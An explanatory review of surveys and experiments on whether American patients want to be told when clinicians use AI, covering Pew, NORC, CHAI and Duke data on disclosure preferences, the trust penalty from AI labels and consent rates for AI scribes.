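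If everyone goes back to both doctors for a second visit, with the same chances as before, about 77 will have had AI used at a visit at least once. About 36 of them will know it, and 41 will not. The total rises because "ever" now covers more visits, not because the doctors use AI more often.

Eight of the patients who would answer yes have heard about the scribe but not the summary. They might still tell a pollster that they understand very well how AI is used in their care.

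### What a "no" can tell us

In the example, 80 patients have heard nothing about AI. The software processed the records of 32 of them and not the other 48, but the appointment looked the same to both groups. Some would tell Pew "no" and others "not sure", depending on temperament or how they understood the question. If they have no other information when choosing between the two answers, a "no" is wrong 40% of the time.

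A patient's "yes" to whether AI has been used in their care can rest on something that happened, such as a doctor asking permission to record. It can also be mistaken, since some people may take any new program on the doctor's screen for AI. But a well-founded "no" requires knowing that none of one's doctors, nurses or radiologists has ever used such a tool, and doctors don't usually announce that they are not using AI. Some people have good grounds for a "no", for example because they have hardly seen a doctor in twenty years. Someone who was in the hospital last winter has much weaker grounds, because many hospitals run risk scores on their inpatients.

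The education figures fit this reading but don't prove it. Postgraduates are the least likely to say no, at 27%. This could be because they know more about AI and are warier of ruling out its use, or because their doctors really do use it more.

For these reasons, the 46% who are not sure are better seen as the minimum share of adults who don't know. People are the best judges of whether they feel sure, so that figure doesn't need to be checked against clinicians' reports. Adding everyone who answered "no" would raise the share to 83%, which is too high because some of them have good reason for their answer. Given the clinicians' figures, many of the "no" answers are probably wrong, but these surveys can't show how many. To find out, researchers would have to ask patients about particular visits and check the answers against records of which software ran.

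Galen Stocking of Pew told CBS News that the 46% reflects "a lack of clarity on the side of the public". Some clinicians are unclear too. In the AMA's survey, 9% of physicians could not say which AI uses their practice offers. In the March poll that TechTarget covered, only 21% of physicians and 36% of nurses knew of a published policy on which uses of generative AI their organisation allows. Some clinicians choose not to mention a tool they know about, but others couldn't fully answer a patient who asked.

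Physicians also don't treat disclosure rules as a priority. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, further requirements to disclose AI use to patients came last. This doesn't mean they oppose telling patients, since a new requirement would hardly make anyone more eager to adopt a tool.

If Pew repeats the question and more people say yes, the rise could come from doctors using more AI or from doctors talking about it more. In the example, the cardiologist could raise the number of patients who know from 20 to 52 just by mentioning the software.

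## Other surveys of the wish to be told

In June and July 2023, researchers at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota asked 2,021 adults a question similar to Pew's. The respondents came from AmeriSpeak, a randomly recruited panel run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. After watching a video about the uses of AI in healthcare, they rated how true it was that "it is important that I am notified" about AI in their own care. *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024) reported that 62.7% answered "very true" and 4.8% "not at all true".

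The remaining 32.5% chose "fairly true" or "somewhat true". The average answer, 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 4, shows roughly how they split. If *f* is the share who said "fairly true":

(1 × 0.048) + 2 × (0.325 − *f*) + 3*f* + (4 × 0.627) = 3.39

This gives an *f* of about 0.18. Among adults, 63% said it was "very true" that they wanted to be told. The share rises to 81% when "fairly true" is included, and to 95% when "somewhat true" is included as well. Pew's 72% lies between the two lower figures, which is about as much agreement as can be expected from differently worded questions.

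The differences between groups also match:

| Group | 2023 survey, average (1 to 4) | Pew 2026, extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 3.14 | 68% |
| Oldest group (60+ in 2023, 65+ in 2026) | 3.57 | 76% |
| White | 3.46 | 75% |
| Hispanic | 3.28 | 66% |
| Black | 3.21 | 67% |
| High school diploma, no college | 3.20 | 67% (includes those without a diploma) |
| Some college | 3.52 | 75% |
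| Postgraduate | 3.51 | 70% |

In both surveys, the wish to be told rises with age and is stronger among White adults than among Black or Hispanic adults, and among people with some college than among those without. The 2023 survey is particularly useful on race because Platt and colleagues recruited extra Black and Hispanic respondents (533 and 516), while Pew had only 349 Black respondents. The pattern was much the same in two panels three years apart, so the racial gap in Pew's results is unlikely to be due to its particular sample or wording.

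Pew's questions don't show whether people want to hear about AI in particular or want to be informed in general. Platt and colleagues compare their results on AI with those of an earlier study that used the same four-point scale to ask about other kinds of notice. The average was 3.39 for AI, 3.15 for the use of people's health information and 3.13 for the use of biospecimens, such as blood or tissue samples. People seem to care somewhat more about being told of AI, but they wanted to be told about all three. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different surveys and the video may have made AI seem more important.

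### Being told and being asked

Pew found that 63% of adults would like more say over AI in their care, but did not ask what kind of say. Two other surveys asked whether people want to give permission.

In November 2025 the polling company Verasight put questions from a University of Michigan team to about 1,000 adults. University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* gives the results:

| Use of AI | Ask permission each time | Notify each time, no permission needed | Neither |
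|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatments or diagnosing | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Notes or after-visit summaries | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Billing or scheduling | 45% | 39% | 16% |

The Michigan team describes this as a strong preference for permission in all three cases. That is generous, because permission was the most popular answer each time but had a majority only for clinical uses. Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare* gives a margin of error of 3.2 points, so even the clinical majority is narrow. The sample is also weaker than Pew's or NORC's, because Verasight finds some respondents through targeted online advertising as well as through random addresses and text messages.

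The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership group that produces guidance on AI for health systems, published a larger survey in January 2026. CHAI (2026) explains that NORC carried it out on the AmeriSpeak panel and that the California Health Care Foundation paid for it. The 1,456 respondents could say that a provider should ask their permission, should tell them and let them refuse, or should tell them without letting them refuse. Seigel and Augenstein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, a presentation from the law firm Manatt, show how many chose each:

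| Use of AI | Ask permission | Tell me, and I can refuse | Tell me, and I can't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health support through chatbots | 62% | 20% | 1.7% |
| Help with a diagnosis | 59% | 22% | 1.5% |
| Suggesting treatments | 59% | 23% | 1.7% |
| Writing or summarising visit notes | 53% | 21% | 3.5% |

The three columns add up to between 77% and 84% who want to be told in some way, close to Pew's figures for notes and diagnosis. Hardly anyone wanted to be told without being able to refuse. In Verasight's survey, about a third of people were content to be told without being asked for permission, but CHAI's survey suggests that a poster in the waiting room would not satisfy most of them. CHAI's answer choices mentioned refusal, and roughly nine in ten of those who wanted to be told but didn't need to be asked still wanted to be able to say no.

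According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, the preference for being asked permission was strongest among younger, poorer and less educated respondents, and among Black and Hispanic respondents, at about 78%. This is surprising because younger, less educated, Black and Hispanic respondents rated being told as less important in both the 2023 and 2026 surveys. Neither of those surveys breaks down its results by income.

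Notice alone may not be worth much to people who doubt that anyone will listen to their objections. Platt and colleagues hint at this when they say the lower score among Black respondents suggests notification may be necessary but not sufficient. Focus groups that the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) held with 172 patients in spring 2025 offer some support. In the CHCF report, *What Californians Are Saying About AI in Health Care* (2025), many Black participants describe doctors who dismissed or misdiagnosed them, and worry that AI tools will have the same biases.

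Some groups may be more inclined to say yes to anything, but that can't easily explain both results. It might explain the result for asking permission, which was the only one of the three answers to begin with "Yes". But in the 2023 survey, agreeing also meant wanting disclosure, and these groups agreed less.

Most of CHCF's participants wanted to be able to opt out, but many said they probably never would. CHCF warns that its groups don't represent all Californians. If the finding is typical, though, a clinic could let patients opt out of its AI scribe and still use it in most visits.

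In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of hospitals' patient and family advisory councils gave an average score of 4.48 out of 5 to the statement that all patients should be informed about how AI is used, but only 3.33, close to neutral, to the need for an opt-out. These advisers were nearly all White, most had at least a bachelor's degree, and they volunteer to advise hospitals, so they may trust hospitals more than most patients do.

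### Smaller studies of patients

Studies of patients at particular hospitals tend to find even more support for disclosure than the national surveys do, but it is harder to know whom their respondents represent.

Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, surveyed patients of San Francisco's public hospital system, which serves many people with low incomes. Of the 313 respondents, 92% wanted to be notified when their clinicians use AI tools. But only 5% of the patients who received the electronic survey completed it, and 71% of respondents had high technology literacy. Hispanic patients make up 42% of the hospital's population but only 23% of respondents, and weighting raised their share only to 30%. The missing patients may well be those with the least English or the least time, and the 92% figure is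 weak evidence of what they want.

*Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (McGhee, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 226 people in Alabama who were waiting for a CT or MRI scan in the summer of 2024. When asked whether medical centers should inform patients about AI that regulators have cleared, 89.2% chose "Yes, patients deserve to know". The other options were "No, informing is not necessary" and being unsure. This sample has an advantage over a national panel because the respondents' own scans gave them a reason to think about the question.

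The word "deserve" encourages a "yes", but it probably made little difference, because 90.3% of the same patients also agreed or strongly agreed with a plainer statement, that they should be informed if AI was applied to their images. How the study recruited patients is a bigger concern. A medical student approached them in person, stayed nearby to answer questions, and didn't count those who declined. McGhee and colleagues also left out 40 people who agreed to take part but didn't finish the survey.

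In the Alabama study, 90.5% of patients also wanted the report to explain any disagreement between the doctor and the software about a scan, an explanation that a general notice could not give.

*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest support for being told among the studies here. In online focus groups held in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 28 of 42 participants (66.7%) thought it important or very important to be told about every use of AI in their care. With so few people, each one changes the figure by more than two points. The participants came from a registry of people who volunteer for health research, and about four in five had at least a bachelor's degree.

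In their comments, some participants wanted to know about AI in surgery, diagnosis or monitoring but not in scheduling or notifications. One thought it was obvious that software handles appointments, but wanted to know about AI that monitors patients, mainly to know whom to contact if something went wrong. Pew's respondents also cared less about scheduling, perhaps because, as this comment suggests, people see no need to be told what they already assume.

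All these studies are American. Stroud and colleagues mention Park's survey of patients in South Korea, which also found that patients prefer to be told when radiologists use AI.

### How wording moves the figure

The figures in these surveys range from 63% to 92%, and much of the difference comes from how the pollsters asked the question and which answers they counted.

Some surveys asked people whether they agreed with a statement, while Pew asked them to rate importance. Sacred Heart University's *Healthcare and AI Poll* (2025) shows why agreement can be a weak test of how much people care. Its 1,500 respondents answered online, and all had used generative AI in the past year. 87.5% agreed that "Patients should always be told when AI is involved in their care" (64.8% strongly and 22.7% somewhat). But 86% also agreed that patients have the right to know if AI helped to develop a drug they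 take. A program that suggested a molecule ten years ago affects a patient's care much less directly than one that reads their X-ray, and few doctors could say which drugs were developed with AI. People may care about both, but it seems more likely that many simply agree with any statement in favour of informing patients.

The surveys also differ in how many strong answers they offered. Pew offered two, "extremely important" and "very important", and 44% chose "extremely important". The other two surveys each offered only one, so their higher figures, 63% for "very true" and 65% for "strongly agree", don't show that people felt more strongly. Pew's respondents seem less eager to be told if only the top answers are compared, but more eager than Sacred Heart's if Pew's top two answers are combined.

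A "not sure" option lowers every other figure. Pew offered one on its main question and 6% took it. Without them, the 72% would be about 76%. The effect is bigger on particular tasks, where Pew let people answer yes, no or not sure, while the Michigan team offered permission, notice or neither. The table gives the share who wanted to be told, by either route:

| Use of AI | Yes/no question (Pew) | Same, leaving out "not sure" | Permission, notice or neither (Michigan) |
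|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Michigan: diagnosis or treatment) | 81% | 89% | 86% |
| Notes (Michigan: notes or visit summaries) | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Scheduling (Michigan: billing or scheduling) | 56% | 63% | 84% |

When people who were not sure are left out, the two surveys have similar results on diagnosis and notes but remain 21 points apart on scheduling. Part of that gap may arise because the Michigan team also included billing, which involves money. The answer options probably explain some of the rest. Two of the three options in the Michigan question involve being told, so someone with no strong opinion can pick notice as the moderate choice. Pew asks the same person to decide whether a clinic should mention its scheduling software, and they may well say no.

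If so, people have firmer views about diagnosis than about scheduling, and a lawmaker could find a poll to support either side on scheduling. In each of these surveys, most people want to be told about AI in diagnosis.

Information given beforehand could shift the answers in either direction. The video in the 2023 survey may have alerted people to uses of AI that worried them, or it may have made AI seem ordinary. Many probably learned something from it, since Phelps and colleagues found in San Francisco that only 43% had heard of AI for diagnosing disease. Pew showed no video, but it had just asked people whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt.

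These comparisons can only suggest how much wording matters, because the surveys also differ in who answered and when. To measure the effect, a pollster would give two versions of the question to random halves of one sample.

### Whether the wish is growing

When Pew's results came out, Healthcare Dive reported that "a growing number of Americans" want doctors to disclose their use of AI. Pew's published results don't support the claim of growth, because they give only the June 2026 figure for the disclosure question. Where Pew has asked the same question before, it prints the earlier answers alongside the new ones, as it does for chatbot use (49% in February 2026 and 51% in June).

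The apparent trend from 2023 to 2026 depends on which 2023 answers count as wanting to be told. If only "very true" counts, the share rose from 63% to 72%. If "fairly true" also counts, it fell from 81% to 72%. The data give no basis for choosing between these comparisons. Platt and colleagues point out that a single survey can't show change and call for studies that follow opinion over time.

Americans may have become more negative about AI in healthcare, which could suggest that their wish to be told about it is growing. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a poll for Ohio State University's medical center, in which 42% of adults were open to AI as part of their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. The share who think AI can make healthcare more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. The 2026 poll had 1,007 respondents and a margin of error of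 3.5 points. If the 2024 poll was about as large, the margin on the change is about 5 points, so the ten-point fall in openness is probably real.

But people can be open to AI and still want to be told about it. In the Alabama survey, 86% of patients wanted AI used on their scans if it could find diseases that would otherwise be missed, and 90% wanted to be told about it. In Sacred Heart's poll, 68% had a positive view of AI and 87.5% thought patients should always be told. People who distrust AI may want to be told so they can refuse it, and people who like it may be curious or want to know how much to rely on a result.

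Even if people who are wary of AI want disclosure more, a fall in openness would hardly move the total. Suppose that 80% of people who are not open to AI want to be told, and 64% of people who are. These numbers are invented. With 52% of adults open to AI, the share who want to be told is:

(0.52 × 64%) + (0.48 × 80%) ≈ 71.7%

When openness drops to 42%, it becomes:

(0.42 × 64%) + (0.58 × 80%) ≈ 73.3%

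The rise is 1.6 points, which is too small for two surveys of Pew's size to detect reliably.

It isn't clear that openness to AI is still falling. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey from November which found that patients are getting more comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment. More than half of adults were comfortable with this if a clinician can review and override the decision. The Ohio State figures, as HealthDay reports them, don't include that condition, so some people could be closed to AI in one poll and comfortable with it in the other.

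AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found that 8% of adults aged 50 and over thought their providers used AI in 2024, and 19% did in 2026. The share more than doubled, although AARP says awareness "has barely moved". About six in ten still didn't know, and only 9% said a provider had ever explained that AI was part of their care. As more people notice AI at the doctor's office, they may care more about being told, or they may get used to it and care less.

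## Experiments on what disclosure does to trust and satisfaction

Surveys show that most Americans want to be told about AI in their care, but not how they react to being told. People may not predict their own reactions well. Stroud and colleagues report that participants in the 2022 focus groups on heart care generally expected their opinion of their provider to stay the same if the provider used AI, and one expected to think more highly of the provider.

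A vignette experiment can test predictions like these. Researchers write an invented case, vary one or more details at random, and ask people to judge the version they receive. For example, 500 people might read a lab message under the name of Joan's doctor, while another 500 read the same message labeled as written by AI. Because people are assigned at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and the label is the likely cause of any sizeable difference in their ratings. Neither group needs to know about the other. The drawback is that the lab results aren't the participants' own, and nothing in their lives depends on the message.

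### The Duke experiment

Duke University's health system in North Carolina ran an experiment on messages much like the one Joan opened. In late 2023 Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, sent invented exchanges to a panel of volunteers, nearly all of them past or current Duke patients, and 1,455 responded. In one exchange a patient asks for a refill, in another about a drug's side effect, and in the third about a scan that may show cancer. Doctors wrote one reply to each question in their usual manner. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote another, which doctors checked and barely changed. Each reply came with a statement that the doctor had written it, a statement that AI had, or no statement at all:

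3 topics × 2 true authors × 3 statements = 18 versions

Chance decided the pairings, so some people read a doctor's words under an AI label, and others read AI's words under a doctor's name. This let the Duke team separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale:

| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
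|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the reply, compared with a doctor | 0.30 higher | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Label names AI, compared with the doctor | 0.13 lower | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| Label names AI, compared with no label | 0.09 lower | 0.01 to 0.17 |

People preferred the AI replies to doctors' replies, but they liked any reply less when its label mentioned AI. The AI replies scored furthest ahead, by 0.43 points, on how cared for people felt. The AI replies also tended to be longer and more detailed, so a doctor with more time might have matched them.

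The last row of the table matters most to a clinic. No honest clinic would put a doctor's name alone on a message that AI wrote, so its real choice is between an AI label and silence, and the difference there is only 0.09 points. Satisfaction was 78% with the AI label, 81% with no label and 82% with the doctor's. A rough margin of error for the three-point gap between the AI label and no label, treating every rating as independent, is:

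1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 1,099 + 0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 1,108) ≈ 3.4 points

The gap in the number of satisfied people could be due to chance. The average scores carry more information, but the interval for the difference between them still nearly reaches zero.

Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had really written the reply, so the two effects can roughly be added. If a clinic adopted AI drafts and labeled them honestly, its replies would then score about 0.21 points higher than doctors' own unlabeled replies, because the gain from the better text (0.30) is larger than the loss from the label (0.09).

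The seriousness of the topic did not significantly change the label's effect, although the study may have been too small to detect a difference. But more of Pew's respondents wanted to be told about AI in diagnosis than in refills. Higher stakes may make people care more about being told without making them dislike the news more.

Unlabelled messages got about the same ratings as messages with the doctor's name, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. That assumption was natural in 2023 but may be less common now, and a patient who suspects AI could give an unlabelled message a lower rating too. *Generative AI as Third Agent* describes a study outside healthcare in which people judged their conversation partners less cooperative when they thought AI was writing the replies.

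The panel is also a limitation. Only 58% of the volunteers Duke contacted responded. Their median age was 57, and about four in five of those whose education Duke knew had a college degree. Other studies have found the same pattern, though. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed health information to 142 people online and 40 in a laboratory, who also trusted AI-written text more and text labeled as AI-written less. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, cite similar results for advertisements and answers to questions.

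Duke then asked participants to rank five ways of disclosing AI, and 893 did. The most popular, ranked first by 33%, was the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke planned to adopt it. But it describes the doctor as the writer and doesn't mention AI, and "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker. Participants may have preferred it partly because it discloses so little. The team never tested this wording on a message, so it's unclear whether it would avoid the small drop in satisfaction.

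### Advice and doctors with an AI label

Two experiments by Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested a label crediting both AI and a doctor, which describes most clinical messages better. Participants read four short exchanges on subjects such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. Everyone saw the same advice, but a third were told it came from a doctor, a third from AI, and a third from AI with a doctor's involvement. The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. The second had 1,230, representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity.

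Reis and colleagues measure each effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the first experiment, people rated the advice as less reliable when the label named AI alone (*d* = 0.28) or AI and a doctor (*d* = 0.29) than when it named only a doctor. Empathy ratings were lower by nearly as much. With effects of this size, a randomly chosen person who saw the doctor's label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw an AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The British participants were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI (*d* of at least 0.31).

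Mentioning the doctor's part did not reduce the penalty, even though Pew found people far more open to AI analyzing scans with a final human review than without one. This may be because Pew's respondents considered both options, while each of Reis's participants saw only one label. A patient who opens a message also sees only one label, and may notice mainly the word "AI" even if they would much prefer a doctor's review when given the choice.

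AI had drafted all of the advice and a doctor had edited it, so only the joint label was accurate. The experiments therefore compare an accurate label with a flattering but false one. Because every group saw a label, they can't show what a clinic would lose by disclosing its use of AI instead of saying nothing.

At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% of those who thought the advice came from a doctor saved the link, compared with 19% for AI and 23% for both together. These differences could be due to chance. People who rated AI's advice lower were apparently still curious about the service, although saving a link is a much smaller step than taking a drug.

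The same team then looked at what happens to the doctor's reputation. For Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 U.S. adults each saw advertisements for family doctors that either left AI out or mentioned one kind of use. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 5:

| Rating | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
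|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI lowered every rating of the doctor. The effects ranged from 0.16, for administrative AI on competence, to 0.41, for AI in treatment on willingness to book, but the three kinds of AI did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings fell even when the AI was administrative, although paperwork and scheduling are the uses people least want to be told about.

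An advertisement is an odd place to learn that a doctor uses AI, and readers may have wondered why the doctor would boast about it. They also knew nothing else about the doctor. One of Stroud's participants explained that their feelings about their own doctor came from personal interaction. Joan has presumably known her doctor for years, so one sentence about software might matter less to her than it did to the advertisement's readers.

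### When mentioning AI does no harm

Two newer experiments found that people's reactions depend on what the AI does and when the doctor looks at its output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the software only highlighted features in pictures of the retina, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

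In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when the software highlighted features, and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Only the last differed significantly from the others. Participants worried that a doctor in a hurry would simply repeat the software's answer, and some suggested that doctors should commit to their own opinion first.

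The second experiment, with 570 participants, tried that suggestion. Without AI, trust averaged 5.17. With AI it was:

| What the software does | Doctor considers it alongside the images | Doctor forms an opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Suggests a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

Software that suggested a diagnosis no longer lowered trust when the doctor had already formed an opinion. Software that only highlighted features raised trust above the level without AI, though it had not done so significantly in the first experiment. The participants averaged about 25 years old and were mostly women and mostly part-time students, so older eye patients might react differently.

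Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) also found a case where AI improved people's view of a professional. Their 166 participants watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot and imagined being the patient. They rated the technician's expertise higher when AI monitored the scan automatically than when there was no AI or when the technician asked it for help. Perhaps participants saw automatic monitoring as good practice but took a request for help as a sign that the technician didn't know what to do.

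These results suggest that doctors can lose less trust by explaining how they used the software than by just saying that AI was involved. If Joan's radiologist read her X-ray before looking at the software's marks, it would be worth telling her so. But many clinics adopt such software to save time, and reading every scan unaided first uses up some of the time saved. A clinic that said it worked this way but didn't would be giving patients false reassurance.

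### Being told and finding out later

A clinic that stays silent also takes a risk, since patients may find out anyway. In *The disclosure dilemma*, an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 participants, Long (2025) compared telling people at the start that AI had written a message with revealing it afterwards. Telling them at the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but the institution behind it kept its credibility. People who weren't told did not suspect AI, but revealing it afterwards substantially damaged the source's trustworthiness.

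Long's experiment on news stories, *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), had a similar result with 997 participants. Naming AI in the byline did not significantly change credibility, but disclosing it late lowered credibility. Neither experiment involved patients. Patients who learn that their doctor's kind message came from software might mind more than newspaper readers would, or they might forgive a doctor they like.

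Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona have studied the loss of trust after disclosure most widely, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that a person had reviewed the AI's work, did not prevent the drop, which matches what Reis and colleagues found for advice. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the use of AI.

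*The transparency dilemma*, the article on these experiments, attributes the drop to a loss of legitimacy, meaning the sense that someone is doing a job in the proper way. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into typicality, commitment and authenticity. With her lab message, Joan might feel that doctors don't normally work like this, that hers is taking a shortcut, or that the sympathetic words aren't really the doctor's own.

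This would explain why software that highlights part of an image does so little harm, since the doctor still visibly does the work. It also suggests that only part of the penalty will fade. AI drafts will seem more typical as they become common, but condolences that the doctor didn't write may seem no more sincere in ten years. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will last.

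### Whether disclosure harms care

One could argue from these experiments that telling patients about AI is bad for them. Suppose an AI draft explains Joan's blood pressure results better than her busy doctor would have. If the AI label makes her trust the message less, remember less of it and skip her pills, disclosure has reduced the benefit to her. Long's 17% is the most worrying figure because it measures what people learned, not just what they thought of the author.

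The evidence on whether disclosure would change how patients act is mixed. Reis's British participants were less willing to follow advice with an AI label. In both German experiments, participants were never significantly less willing to follow the doctor's advice with AI than without it. Schaffernak and colleagues warn that people may have wanted to follow the advice regardless, because every invented visit ended with a worrying result. Outside medicine, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and an AI label did not reduce that effect.

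These answers are all about hypothetical situations, so it is hard to know how many people would really skip their pills. In November 2026, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues still described the effect of AI tools on whether patients follow recommendations as "not clear" in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*.

The label is also only one of several influences on how credible people find health advice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026) showed 1,502 U.S. adults advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, the nurse's advice averaged 3.53 for credibility, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46 and advice that went against them 3.12, so the content mattered about as much as the source. This is a harsher test than most disclosures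 would be, because the AI replaced the nurse entirely. The effect also differed between people, with those more sceptical of doctors and medicine tending to rate the AI nurse as more competent.

Several of these studies also excluded people who hadn't taken in the label. Reis and colleagues excluded 9% of their British recruits for naming the wrong source, and Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who made that mistake. In a clinic, many patients will never read a disclosure at the bottom of a message, so the average effect on patients could be smaller than in the experiments. Patients would be less likely to miss a disclosure that a doctor says aloud.

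Some loss of trust may be useful. The experiments used text that doctors had checked, so participants who trusted it less were, in a sense, making a mistake. Joan can't be sure that her message is as good. If it mentions a neurologist she has never discussed with anyone, knowing that AI wrote the draft gives her a reason to phone the office instead of assuming that her doctor knows something she doesn't. In an experiment that measures only trust, her caution would appear only as a loss of trust. To find out whether disclosure helps patients catch errors, researchers would have to put some errors in the messages.

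Cavalier and colleagues conclude that clinics should tell patients when they use AI. They point out that satisfaction stayed high with the AI label, and argue that patients have a right to relevant information even if it makes them slightly less satisfied. The point about satisfaction is convincing for message drafts, where the label lowered it by about a tenth of a point, but less so for a family doctor whose new patients may go elsewhere, since the effect on booking was larger.

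### How this fits with wanting to be told

Disclosure makes people less satisfied, yet 72% of Americans call it extremely or very important. These findings are consistent, because people have more reason to want a fact that would change their opinion than one that wouldn't. Someone buying a used car, for example, wants to know whether it has been in a crash, and thinks less of the car if it has. The lower ratings are therefore no evidence that patients would rather not know.

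The higher ratings for unlabelled replies also do not show that patients are content not to be told about AI. If participants in the Duke study assumed that the doctor had written those replies, some of their satisfaction depended on not knowing. Participants in Long's study reacted badly when they learned that a similar assumption was wrong, and Pew's respondents may have had such a discovery in mind when they said they wanted to be told.

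The two results may also come partly from different people. The average rating would drop by 0.09 points if nine people in a hundred rated the message one point lower and the other 91 didn't change their rating. Those nine could be among the people who most want disclosure, or among the few who would rather not be told. Duke did not ask its participants whether they wanted to be told, so its data can't show which.

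Finally, Pew's respondents may have wanted more than a label. Some of Schaffernak's participants said they would have trusted the decision more if the doctor had explained the AI in detail, especially its benefits. A line saying that AI wrote the message doesn't tell Joan why her doctor uses the software or how carefully anyone checked the result. It is uncertain whether a fuller explanation would reduce the penalty. Even in journalism, where researchers have studied AI labels for some time, little is known about how the amount of detail affects readers' trust, according to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026).

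## What happens in clinics that tell patients about AI note-taking

Participants in the experiments judged invented doctors and messages, but researchers can study disclosure in real clinics that use ambient AI scribes. Doctors often ask for permission before the software records a visit, so patients learn about the AI and researchers can count how many agree to its use. In Pew's survey, 72% of respondents said a provider should tell them when AI is used for note-taking.

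### A short explanation and a longer one

A fuller explanation seems to have made patients less willing to consent at NYU Langone Health, a large academic health system in New York. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied 18 clinicians who were using an AI scribe and surveyed 103 patients. Of the patients, 84 (81.6%) consented when given only basic information about the tool, compared with 57 (55.3%) when given details of its AI features, the data storage and the company's involvement.

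The "consented" figures, 81.6% and 55.3%, appear to be answers to sample wording in an online survey, so they are best taken as what people said they would do rather than as decisions made in an exam room. The NYU team recruited the patients through Dscout, an app for research surveys, and paid them $30 each for about an hour. All were NYU Langone patients who said they had already had a visit with a scribe. Some questions were about those visits, while others were about hypothetical situations, including how a clinic might ask for consent.

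If the same 103 people judged both versions, as seems likely, the drop is too large to be chance. The cause is less clear because the longer version added several facts at once. The involvement of the scribe's vendor is a likely reason, since 61 patients (59.2%) did not want their data shared with that company.

The way the team found its patients could have biased the figures in either direction. Patients who have had a visit with an AI scribe probably include few who refuse them, which would make agreement look too high. But it is easier to say no to an app than to a doctor, which would make agreement look too low. The patients were also young (37 on average), and about four in five had at least a college degree, so they may have had firmer views about data than most people.

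Most of them were not against the scribe itself. 77 patients (74.8%) were comfortable or very comfortable with their doctor using one. Many accepted the tool but objected to the company having their data, and the published totals show roughly how many. If 84 of 103 people accepted the short explanation and 61 did not want their data to go to the vendor, the overlap must be at least:

84 + 61 − 103 = 42

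So at least half of the people who said yes after the short explanation had an objection that their doctor would not learn about from the yes alone. A fuller conversation might have brought it out. Nearly all the patients (98.1%) said knowing who had access to the recordings was important or very important to their decision.

### How few patients refuse

In real clinics, refusal seems to be much rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Aaron Tierney and colleagues on the AI scribe at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused it. According to Kaiser Permanente's summary of that paper, 7,260 physicians used the scribe in 2,576,627 visits between October 2023 and December 2024.

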